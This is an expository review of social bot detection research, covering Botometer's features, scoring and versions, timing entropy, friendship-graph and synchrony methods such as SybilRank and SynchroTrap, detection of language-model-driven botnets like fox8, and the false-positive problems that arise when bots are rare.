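User features describe the account itself, including its age in days, the length of its username and the number of digits in it, whether the owner kept the default picture, and how many tweets, retweets and replies it posts per hour. Detection software reads most of them directly from Twitter's records. Someone who needs hundreds of accounts quickly will tend to have new ones with bare profiles and automatically generated names, while many people have had the same account for years. But an operator can also get old accounts, and a real person who joined last week may look suspicious. Detection software also loses features when a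 platform changes what it discloses. *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) reports that detectors lost an important one in 2019, when Twitter stopped revealing whether an account had location tagging switched on.

Friend features describe an account's contacts. Varol and colleagues look at four groups: accounts it retweets, accounts it mentions, accounts that retweet it and accounts that mention it. For each, they measure the distribution of account ages and follower counts and the share of members with a default profile and picture, among other things. These features help because simple bots tend to retweet one another, while people mostly follow other people. A bot can disguise itself by retweeting celebrities, but it has less control over who retweets or mentions it. However, many ordinary people get few mentions, which leaves little to measure.

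Network features describe the connections around an account. The software builds one network from retweets, one from mentions and one from hashtags, linking any two hashtags that appear in the same tweet. It measures properties such as density, the share of possible links that exist. For example, five hashtags can form ten pairs. A bot that attaches all five to every tweet in a campaign creates all ten links, for a density of 1, while a person who uses them in different conversations might create only two, for a density of 0.2. But devoted fans also repeat hashtags, and many of these networks are small because the software collects only an account's latest 200 tweets. Connections are more useful for detecting bots when an investigator compares many accounts at once.

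Content features measure the length of tweets, the variety of their words and the grammar statistics described above. A spambot that fills in a few templates has a narrow vocabulary and repetitive grammar. Among older spambots, which mostly advertised products, the most informative feature was how much the use of adjectives varied from tweet to tweet. These features depend on language tools made for English. Varol and colleagues found that their models gave high bot scores to people who tweet in several languages, so they added a second classifier that ignores language. Fluent text from a language model is a more serious problem because it lacks the narrow vocabulary and repetitive grammar of template spam.

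Sentiment features measure emotional tone. The software looks up words in lists that rate them for happiness, valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much in control they sound), averages the ratings, and counts emoticons. Bots that promote or attack a political candidate may repeat one emotional message, and the variety of arousal scores across tweets was the most informative feature for detecting them. Word lists misread sarcasm. Operators can also ask a language model to write in any tone, although Pagan and colleagues found that models still had trouble matching people's emotional tone on social media.

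Varol and colleagues also trained a model on each class of features alone. User features and content features each gave an AUROC above 0.9, and every other class gave more than 0.8. The ten best features together reached 0.9, so most of the 1,150 features repeat information that others supply.

### Timing and entropy

Timing features record how often an account posts and how long it waits between posts. A program on a timer leaves equal gaps. People post several times in a few minutes and then stop to work or sleep. To express this difference as one number, researchers sort the gaps into bins by length and compute the entropy,

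H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of gaps that fall in bin i. The result, in bits, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which bin the next gap will fall in.

Suppose there are eight bins. If an account posts exactly every 30 minutes, all its gaps fall in one bin, so p is 1, log₂ 1 is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If the gaps spread evenly over the eight bins, each p is 1/8, log₂(1/8) is −3, and the entropy is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits, the maximum for eight bins. An account with half its gaps in one bin and a quarter in each of two others has an entropy of 1.5 bits.

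*Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter* (Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman, 2011) measured the entropy of the time gaps between retweets of the same link. The gaps varied widely when people were retweeting. Automated retweets came at fixed intervals or in bursts with many gaps of zero seconds, so their entropy was lower.

The entropy of the gaps between posts depends on the width of the bins, as *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) points out. If a bot waits a random time between 10 and 50 minutes before each post, every gap falls in the same one-hour bin and the entropy is 0. With five-minute bins, the gaps spread evenly over eight bins and the entropy is 3 bits. Entropy also depends on the number of posts. Four gaps can occupy at most four bins, so their entropy can't exceed 2 bits, and a person who rarely posts may look as regular as a machine.

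Not all bots have low entropy in their posting times. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016) examined Twitter accounts in Singapore and found that bots broadcasting information posted at more concentrated times than people did, while spam bots posted at more varied times. This may be because sleep and work confine people to certain hours, while a spam program can post at any time. An entropy score near zero suggests a timer, but an unusually high score can also be a sign of automation, so a single cutoff would miss one kind of bot or the other.

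Other timing tests can detect patterns that the entropy of the gaps between posts can miss. *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* checks whether an account's posts are spread evenly across the minutes of the hour and the seconds of the minute, as human posts should be. A bot that posts at exactly nine, one and six o'clock fails this test even though the gaps between its posts differ. *Analyzing time series activity of Twitter political spambots* (2021) uses permutation entropy, which measures how predictable the order of longer and shorter gaps is.

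### How BotOrNot computed a score

Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe how the first version of the detector learned to combine these features:

1. The team collected labeled accounts. It took about 15,000 bots from the accounts that Lee's honeypots had trapped and about 16,000 legitimate users. For each account it downloaded up to 200 recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned the account, or 5.6 million tweets in all.
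2. Software computed more than a thousand features for each account, turning it into a long row of numbers with a label, "bot" or "human".
3. A learning program used these rows to build a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the account is less than 100 days old and whether most of its posts are retweets, and ends with a vote for "bot" or "human". The trees differ because each one learns from a different random selection of the data. An account's score is the share of trees that vote "bot", so if 83 trees out of 100 do, the score is 0.83.
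4. The team tested the forest by ten-fold cross-validation. It divided the accounts into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Without this precaution, a forest could score well merely by memorizing the accounts.

BotOrNot used seven random forests, one for each class of feature and one for all the features combined, so a user could see that an account had, for example, a suspicious profile but ordinary contacts.

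The overall random forest reached an AUROC of 0.95, which Ferrara and colleagues called accuracy. But AUROC measures how often the forest scores a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human. Labeling accounts is harder because the same cutoff applies to all of them, and some humans score higher than some bots. If bot and human scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that their averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart. The best cutoff then labels about 88 percent of accounts correctly when half of them are bots.

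Real results were close to this. After adding newer accounts to the data, Varol and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.94. At the best cutoff, the detector wrongly flagged 15 percent of human accounts and missed 11 percent of bots, so it would be right 87 percent of the time on equal numbers of bots and people.

The AUROC of 0.95 also applies only to accounts like those in Lee's collection, which dates from 2009 and 2010. Davis and colleagues warned that it probably overstated the detector's performance on current bots. To check, Varol and colleagues had volunteers label 3,000 more recent accounts by hand. The AUROC of the forest trained on the old data fell to 0.85. The old bots' scores had peaked around 0.9, but the newer bots' scores peaked around 0.6, while human scores peaked around 0.1 in both collections. Part of the drop probably occurred because the team took 300 accounts from each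 tenth of the score range, which gave borderline accounts a larger share of the test than they have on Twitter. Training on both collections raised the AUROC to 0.94.

### Botometer's later versions

The developers kept adding new bots to the training data and changing how the software produced its scores. *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) gives the dates of the four main versions.

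| Version | Released | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (BotOrNot) | May 2014 | Learned from the honeypot accounts |
| V2 | May 2016 | Added accounts that volunteers had labeled |
| V3 | May 2018 | Added newer kinds of bots and an estimated probability |
| V4 | September 2020 | Used a separate classifier for each kind of bot |
| BotometerLite | With V4 | Used only profile data, for speed |
| Botometer X | June 2024 | Looked up old scores instead of collecting new data |

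V3 tried to fix a misunderstanding. Many users read a score of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance that the account was a bot, when it meant only that 70 percent of the trees had voted that way. The website therefore began to display scores from 0 to 5 and added a separate figure, the Complete Automation Probability, which takes the base rate into account through Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) P(bot) / [P(S | bot) P(bot) + P(S | human) (1 − P(bot))],

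where S is the account's score and P(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots. Suppose a score is five times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts were bots, an account with that score would have an 83 percent chance of being one. Botometer V3 set P(bot) at 15 percent, which lowers the chance to 47 percent. The 15 percent was the upper end of the range, 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts, that Varol and colleagues had estimated with an earlier version of the same detector. If that version was biased, the probabilities inherited the bias.

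*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) gives the example of an account with a raw score of 0.96 and a Complete Automation Probability of 90 percent. One in ten accounts with scores at least that high would be human. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of 10 percent, but the false-positive rate is the share of all humans whom the detector flags, which would be at most 2 percent here if 15 percent of accounts are bots.

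*Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) found that human accounts resemble one another across datasets but different kinds of bots don't. For example, adjectives revealed the spambots, while an unusual ratio of accounts followed to followers revealed fake followers, which operators sell to inflate somebody's audience. V4 therefore changed the design to use one forest for humans and six for bots: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, astroturf (accounts that fake popular support), financial bots and others.

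The forest with the most decisive result determined the final score. Suppose the human forest gave an account 0.3, where a low score means "human". The software would count this as 0.7 in favor of a human. If the astroturf forest gave the account 0.8 and every other bot forest gave it less, the software would convert the astroturf forest's 0.8 into the final score.

According to the figures in *Botometer 101*, V4 was trained on about 37,600 bots and 26,400 human accounts. Almost half of the bots came from a single collection of spam accounts, and the training data no longer included the honeypot accounts. V4 had an AUROC of 0.99 in cross-validation, but this again describes accounts that resemble the training data. How well Botometer does on other accounts has long been disputed.

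BotometerLite used only the profile information that came attached to every tweet, so it could score more than eight million accounts a day. Botometer V4 needed tweets from each account, and Twitter let a developer fetch these for at most 43,200 accounts a day, so a study of a million accounts took weeks. BotometerLite could also score accounts in old archives of tweets. Its developers accepted some loss of accuracy in return.

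In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended free access to its API, and the original Botometer could no longer collect the data it needed. According to the notes for *botometer*, a software package from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), Botometer X has relied since June 2024 on BotometerLite scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. Users can look up an account's score from May 2023, but accounts opened later have no score in the archive. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* adds that the service can calculate new scores if users get the data from X and supply it themselves.

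### How bots and people behaved

Ferrara and colleagues report which features best distinguished bots from people in the early training data. Bots retweeted more, had longer usernames and had newer accounts. They posted fewer original tweets, replies and mentions, and other users retweeted them less.

Some of these differences depended on which bots researchers had collected. For *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues had four students label 3,535 accounts that were active in April 2016. The bots averaged 303 tweets and retweets a month, compared with 192 for people, and generally retweeted 2.2 times as often. But among accounts with more than nine million followers, humans retweeted more than bots, and overall the bot accounts were slightly older than the human ones.

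Gilani and colleagues counted any consistently automated account as a bot, including the feeds of CNN, BBC World and *National Geographic*. Lee's honeypots had instead attracted accounts seeking followers, many of which Twitter suspended within weeks. A recent creation date may therefore be a better sign of spam than of automation.

Pozzana and Ferrara (2018), in *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, looked for a difference between bots and people that would depend less on a bot's purpose. They reasoned that people's behavior changes as they use a platform, because they get tired and see more posts to react to, while a program's behavior need not change. They collected 16 million tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French presidential election. Using Botometer scores, they classified accounts above 0.53 as bots and those below 0.4 as humans, and excluded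 those in between.

Pozzana and Ferrara then divided each account's activity into sessions, starting a new one whenever the account had been silent for an hour. To compare sessions of similar length, they used only those with 20 to 25 posts, which left about 13,000 human sessions and 1,500 bot sessions. As their sessions went on, people retweeted, replied and mentioned other users more often, and the text they wrote got shorter. Bots showed no clear trend on any of these measures. People also retweeted more than bots throughout these sessions, the opposite of the early finding.

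The trends among people are fairly convincing, because all four go in the expected direction and Botometer didn't use sessions to assign the labels. The evidence that bots don't change is weaker. There were about a ninth as many bot sessions, which makes the averages for bots roughly three times as uncertain, so a small trend could have gone unnoticed. The bot group also included only accounts that Botometer recognized as bots, and it may have labeled bots that imitated people better as human.

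Pozzana and Ferrara also tested whether session information helps to identify bots, using millions of tweets from genuine users and from the newer spambots collected by Cresci and colleagues. A model that used only basic features of each tweet, such as its length and whether it was a reply, had an AUROC of about 0.83. Adding three session features raised this to 0.97. However, they obtained each figure by taking the best of ten trained models and testing it on the full dataset, including tweets it was trained on. In ordinary cross-validation, the models with session information averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, so the gain from 0.83 to 0.97 is probably overstated.

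### What still works against language-model bots?

A language model replaces the part of a bot that writes. This should weaken content and sentiment features most, since the program that logs in and posts may be no more sophisticated than before. But the best-documented early group of language-model bots was also good at hiding in other ways.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the botnet because its operator was careless. ChatGPT's refusals often included the phrase "as an AI language model", and some bots posted these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of the accounts were probably not bots, since about 76 in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

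Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets but took their articles from real ones. Yang and Menczer collected every account in the data that linked to these sites and identified 1,140 bots, which they called the fox8 botnet after one of the sites. The bots had posted 1,205 tweets that revealed they were automated. About 81 percent of these were refusals to write harmful content, but that doesn't mean most of the bots' posts were harmful, because harmless requests seldom trigger a refusal.

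The fox8 accounts looked ordinary individually. Most were more than seven years old. On average they had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted about 150 tweets, in a balanced mix of original posts, replies and retweets. Many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Botometer detected almost none of them when the threshold was set at the middle of its 0-to-5 scale. This version of Botometer was trained before ChatGPT existed, but the accounts' profiles and activity, as well as their text, resembled those of people. The accounts could be recognized as a group because they followed one another and promoted the same sites.

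Yang and Menczer then tried to identify the bots from their text alone by averaging the scores that an OpenAI detector gave to each account's tweets. On the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts, this method had an F1 of 0.84. When they applied the same cutoff to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it flagged 815, or 41 percent. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the mistakes were accounts with one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cutoff.

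TRACE-Bot, a detector that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *TRACE-Bot*, combines text scores with the other evidence. It uses three kinds of data:

- Profile data include the name, biography, creation date, settings and follower counts. The language model GPT-2 turns the written parts into numbers.
- Behavior data record the order of an account's posts as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. Software then compresses the string, as it would a file. A bot that always repeats the same routine produces something like ORPORPORP, which compresses well, while a person's string is usually less regular.
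- Text data come from two detectors of AI writing, which score every tweet. TRACE-Bot uses the average, spread, highest and lowest scores and the share of tweets above a threshold.

A small neural network combines all of these and labels the account. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested it on Fox8-23, which contains the fox8 bots and the human accounts that Yang and Menczer had paired with them, and on BotSim-24, which has 1,906 bots from a simulation and 1,000 genuine users. They trained on 60 percent of the accounts, used 20 percent to adjust the system, and tested on the rest. The full system was 98.5 percent accurate on Fox8-23, where it mislabeled seven of 456 accounts, and 97.5 percent accurate on BotSim-24. They also measured what happened when they removed some of the data:

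| Data used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behavior only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Behavior and text scores | 92.8% | 78.3% |

In tests by Wang, Lin and colleagues, the profile alone did as well as the profile, text scores and behavior combined on Fox8-23, and slightly better on BotSim-24. These results don't support their conclusion that the three kinds of data work best together. When the profile was missing, though, combining text scores and behavior worked better than using either alone on Fox8-23.

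This does not show that profiles reliably reveal language-model bots. The fox8 profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency, so a system could learn to detect this botnet by its subject. The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from collections that researchers made years before the bots appeared. Twitter changed what it disclosed about accounts between those dates, so some of the profile data may reflect when researchers collected an account rather than whether a bot ran it. The BotSim-24 bots came from a simulation, and real operators may write different profiles. A fairer test would use people and bots from the same months who discuss the same subjects, and would include botnets that were not in the system's training data.

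Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested TRACE-Bot only on English-language content and not on older kinds of bots. Profiles are also among the easiest parts of an account for an operator to improve, because a language model can write a believable biography as readily as a believable reply.

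## What can be seen only by comparing accounts?

The fox8 accounts looked ordinary individually but stood out as a group, because behavior that is unremarkable in one account may be very unlikely in many accounts at once. For example, many people change their usernames, but *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes six Twitter accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves. The names included @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and the accounts tried to raise money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

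Pacheco and colleagues treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination, meaning that accounts act together more closely than independent people would. A detector such as Botometer estimates whether software runs an account, while comparing accounts shows whether they act independently, whoever or whatever runs them. A comparison might therefore reveal one person running thirty accounts by hand, but it would miss a bot with no partners. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their datasets. Coordinated accounts tended to score higher than others, but in two of the three datasets most coordinated accounts scored as human.

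### Following the friendships

Sybils can easily befriend one another, but an operator has to persuade real people to accept them. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, used this difference to build SybilRank, a system for networks where friendship is mutual. It works as follows:

1. Staff check a few accounts by hand and choose real ones as trusted seeds. The software divides a fixed amount of "trust" among the seeds.
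2. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and collects the shares they send. An account's trust is then proportional to the chance that someone who started at a seed, and moved to a random friend in each round, would be there.
3. The software stops after a few rounds, before much trust has crossed the few friendships that connect real users to sybils.
4. It divides each account's trust by the number of friends, because popular accounts collect more trust merely by having more friends.
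5. It ranks the accounts by this score, and staff inspect them from the bottom up.

The paper works through an example with five real users and four sybils, joined by a single friendship. Two real users are seeds and start with 324 units of trust each. In the first round, the seed with two friends gives each of them 162 units, and the seed with three friends gives each 108. After four rounds, the accounts have these amounts:

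| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | 131 | 44 |
| Seed | 2 | 93 | 47 |
| Real user | 3 | 144 | 48 |
| Real user | 2 | 92 | 46 |
| Real user with a sybil friend | 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Sybil with a real friend | 3 | 54 | 18 |
| Sybil | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| Sybil | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| Sybil | 2 | 12 | 6 |

All five real users score above all four sybils. If the software ran for more than 50 rounds, every account would end up with about 27 units per friend and the ranking would be useless.

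In each round, an account's score becomes the average of its friends' previous scores. A sybil whose friends are mostly sybils therefore scores low, but one whose friends are all real scores about as well as a real person. If each of the other three sybils in the example also befriended a different real user, the real users could score between 20 and 25 after four rounds and the sybils between 18 and 22, with three of the sybils outranking one of the real users. SybilRank could realistically fail this way, since many Facebook users accepted friend requests from Boshmaf and colleagues' bots.

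The method nevertheless worked well on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. They then sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000 and found that about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Only about 5 percent of the accounts that users had reported were fake. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped to about 50 percent and then to 10, which Cao and colleagues attribute to fakes with many real friends. These figures measure precision. Recall is unknown because Tuenti kept its estimate of missed fakes confidential.

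Tuenti may also have been an easy case, because people could join only by invitation, so every fake account started with a link to its inviter. By contrast, Cao and colleagues report that 70 percent of the fakes another team detected on the Chinese network Renren had no links to other fakes. If a fake account's friends are all real, its links give SybilRank little evidence that it is fake.

Later systems use people's responses to friend requests. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and passes less trust through them. On Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. *Friend or Faux* (2020) introduces SybilEdge, which considers whom an account tries to befriend and whether those people respond as they usually do to real users. When Facebook tested it on new accounts that had sent only a few friend requests, its AUROC was above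 0.9.

### Acting in step

Even sybils with real friends usually have a job to do together, such as making a link look popular. Suppose that 1,000 accounts act independently, and that each posts a particular link in a given minute with probability 0.001. On average there will be one post a minute. The chance of exactly k posts is

P(k) = C(1000, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from 1,000. Adding this up for k of ten or more gives about 0.00000011. Ten or more posts would therefore occur in about one minute in nine million, or once in 18 years.

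Ten posts in a minute are therefore strong evidence against independence, but only if someone already had a reason to watch this group. A platform that watched 100,000 groups of this size, each with its own link, would see about 15 such coincidences a day without any coordination. The evidence is much stronger if the same ten accounts post within a minute of each other again. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten accounts from 1,000, so if all the accounts were equally active, the same ten would practically never coincide twice by chance.

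CopyCatch, a Facebook system described by Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), searched for groups of at least n users who had all Liked the same m or more Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling inside one time window. The windows for different Pages could be months apart, so an operator could not avoid a match just by waiting between Pages. Facebook also flagged users who matched the group on most of the Pages.

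Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but the paper uses 20 users, five Pages and one week as an example. Under those limits, an operator with 1,000 accounts could have all of them Like four Pages, but every further Page could get only 19 Likes a week. Across 100 Pages, the operator could produce 5,824 Likes in a week, compared with 100,000 without the limits.

This calculation is for an operator who fills up one Page after another. If each account instead Liked 30 of the 100 Pages, chosen at random, the operator could add 30,000 Likes at once, with well under a one-in-a-thousand chance that any 20 accounts would share five Pages. Flagging partial matches would catch some of these schemes, but the limit is looser than the example suggests.

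When Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had flagged, they found deceit behind all of them. With so few groups, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 13 percent. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 involved malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or trickery, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people. A system that judged accounts one by one might have classified these as genuine, since they had real profiles and friends.

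*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to actions that accounts can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Its system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions if they involve the same object, such as an internet address or a followed account, and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct ones. If one account performs ten actions, another performs eight, and six match, the similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and flags large connected groups.

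In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked samples and confirmed at least 99 percent. When Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendship graph, some of the flagged accounts ranked in the middle or near the top, probably because hijacked accounts keep their owners' friends.

An operator can evade SynchroTrap by spreading actions over more time or more internet addresses. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one object undetected, but for a week divided into one-hour windows the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, too high to restrain anyone. The cost of evasion is a better defense, because customers who buy Likes or followers often set deadlines, which leave operators less time to spread out the actions.

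### Networks of shared behavior

Pacheco and colleagues turned these systems into a general method. An investigator chooses a trace that accounts might share, such as links, images, retweets or posting times, and records which accounts left which traces. Popular traces count for less, since it isn't suspicious for many people to mention the same celebrity. The investigator then connects accounts with similar traces, keeps the strongest connections and examines the resulting groups.

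The method needs no labeled examples of bots, so it isn't limited to the kinds of bots a detector was trained on. But it needs a threshold for deciding which connections between accounts to keep. In three of the five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5 or 1 percent. Such a threshold will leave some "coordinated" accounts in any dataset, even one made up of independent people. The team therefore recommends inspecting the groups by hand, and suggests shuffling the data in future work to see how much similarity chance alone would produce.

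### When real people act together

The calculation with 1,000 accounts assumed that the probability of posting stays at 0.001. If it rises to 0.01 in the minute after a news alert, the expected number of posts is ten, and the chance of ten or more is 54 percent. If one minute in a thousand is like this, bursts of ten or more posts will occur about every 31 hours instead of every 18 years. These bursts can occur without the people communicating, because they have all read the same news.

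Looking for repeated matches helps with breaking news, because different people usually react to different stories. It helps less with fans who agree to post a hashtag every Friday at eight, or with activists who coordinate their posts, because the same accounts act together each time. Pacheco and colleagues searched one day of tweets from before the 2018 US midterm elections, and the largest group they found was 404 accounts using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump whenever gun violence killed someone. Software sent the tweets, but the account owners had presumably chosen to take part. Among tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the method picked out groups sharing images on both sides, but it could not show whether either side was using fake accounts.

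A news site's share button can make strangers post identical text. Similar behavior can come from a shared cause, genuine agreement or a single operator, and only the last involves sybils. A platform can look for a common operator in login records, as SynchroTrap does with internet addresses. That evidence isn't conclusive either, since more than 100,000 Facebook users a day may log in through the same address. Outside researchers usually can't see login records, so they have to infer common control from public behavior.

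### Varying the words

Many coordinated accounts still make little effort to hide. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 accounts behind Chinese-language coordinated activity in the Japanese-language part of X. It found that most of the activity was crude and commercial. X had suspended 97 percent of the accounts by the time of the study, and only 0.038 percent of the posts made political claims. However, such a study counts only the coordination its methods can detect. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites recent research in which coordinated accounts changed their posting intervals and imitated the language of genuine communities.

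A language model can easily give every account its own wording. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested whether such accounts still leave traces, using 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram. The messages date from March to August 2025, a period that included the June war between Israel and Iran. The researchers inserted campaigns of five to 20 fake channels into two-week stretches of this real data. A language model wrote the fake channels' posts, with ten ordinary ones a day and either one or four promoting an invented claim.

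The researchers created the campaigns, so they knew which channels were part of them. They generated each campaign three times and tried several detectors on it. The table gives the AUROC for telling campaign channels from real ones.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUROC | Harder campaign | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
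| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded claims with invented names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumors without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector of shared links also worked perfectly when the campaign used a link, but was useless otherwise. Operators can easily reword posts, stagger them and leave out links, so these older signals now catch mainly careless campaigns. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, because varying the words does not hide that the channels keep making the same claim. This detector used software that represents each post as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and it could match an English post with a Russian one.

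A campaign channel can hide by posting campaign material less often. If it publishes ten ordinary posts and four campaign posts a day, it shares about 29 percent of its output with its partners, but with one campaign post a day it shares only 9 percent. Real channels that relay the same news agencies can be at least that similar. Even with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.94, on average at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to a campaign. In the harder of the two cases, a threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of the campaign channels also flagged 16.6 percent of the real ones. With ten campaign channels and about 195 real ones, that is roughly 32 real channels flagged along with eight campaign channels.

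Most false positives were real channels that resembled one another. The detector flagged 29 percent of channels that collect reports from public sources and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The detector of similar wording made different mistakes, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little, but a platform that relied on either detector could treat some political communities as suspicious because their members cover the same events.

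These campaigns were simpler than real ones might be. The fake channels had only two weeks of history, and their operator didn't adapt to detection. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, is also well behind today's best models, which may vary their claims as well as their wording.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulation where language models wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. The detector that looks for similar meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61 there. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. The score also fell because the campaign channels published more ordinary posts than in the first experiment. Real platforms could move in this direction if people increasingly have language models write their posts, though probably not as far, because people use different models and instructions.

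In some of the simulations, ordinary channels saw the campaign's posts and began to repeat its claims. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that these channels are among the most likely to be mistaken for members of the campaign. The evidence for this is modest. In one pair of runs, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the claims, but it also flagged about half of those that hadn't. The problem would exist even with a better detector, because someone a campaign has persuaded posts much the same things as the campaign's own accounts.

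## How far can a detector's verdict be trusted?

In the harder Telegram campaign, about four of every five channels that the detector comparing meanings flagged were real, because real channels far outnumbered campaign channels. People presumably outnumber bots on most platforms too, so a detector that rarely flags a person can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

### When bots are rare

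Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of bots and clears 95 percent of humans. If 1 percent of accounts are bots, 10,000 accounts include 100 bots, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 humans, or 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, or 15 percent, are bots. In general,

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F),

where b is the base rate, H is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The same detector does much better where bots are more common:

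| Base rate | Bots flagged per 10,000 accounts | Humans flagged per 10,000 accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are bots | Share of all accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 9.3% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% | 17.8% |

Counting flagged accounts is also a poor way to estimate how many bots there are. When 1 percent of accounts are bots, this detector flags nearly six times that many, and if there were no bots it would still flag 5 percent. Someone who knows both error rates can correct the count. If s is the share of accounts that the detector flags, then

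b = (s − F) / (H − F).

If s is 9.25 percent, the formula gives 0.0425/0.85, or 5 percent. But if the false-positive rate, F, were 8 percent, the same s would mean 1.5 percent of accounts were bots, and if F were 2 percent, it would mean 8.2 percent. A few points of uncertainty about F can therefore obscure the quantity a researcher wants to measure. Much of the dispute over bot research is about F.

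### Tests on known people and known bots

Most of that dispute concerns Botometer, which social scientists have used far more than any other detector. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested its third version on 4,134 Twitter accounts. These included 516 members of the German parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 955 bots, most of which identified themselves as bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's own team had labeled. A program collected every account's score daily for three months in 2019.

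The detector's AUROC was 0.85 overall. It was 0.93 for telling American politicians from the English-language bots, but only 0.77 for telling German politicians from the same bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots and applied the cutoff used in a study of a German election, 0.76 out of 1. Precision was 59 percent and recall was 20 percent. When the German politicians were the only human accounts, precision fell to 24 percent and recall to 10 percent.

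The 59 percent implies that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5 percent of humans. Even so, 41 percent of the accounts it flagged were human, because humans far outnumbered bots and the strict cutoff missed most of the bots.

The scores also changed from day to day. The same cutoff classified 27 percent of the English-language bots, 7 percent of the German politicians and 0.6 percent of the American politicians as bots on some days and as humans on others. A study that collected scores in a single week might have reached a different result a month later.

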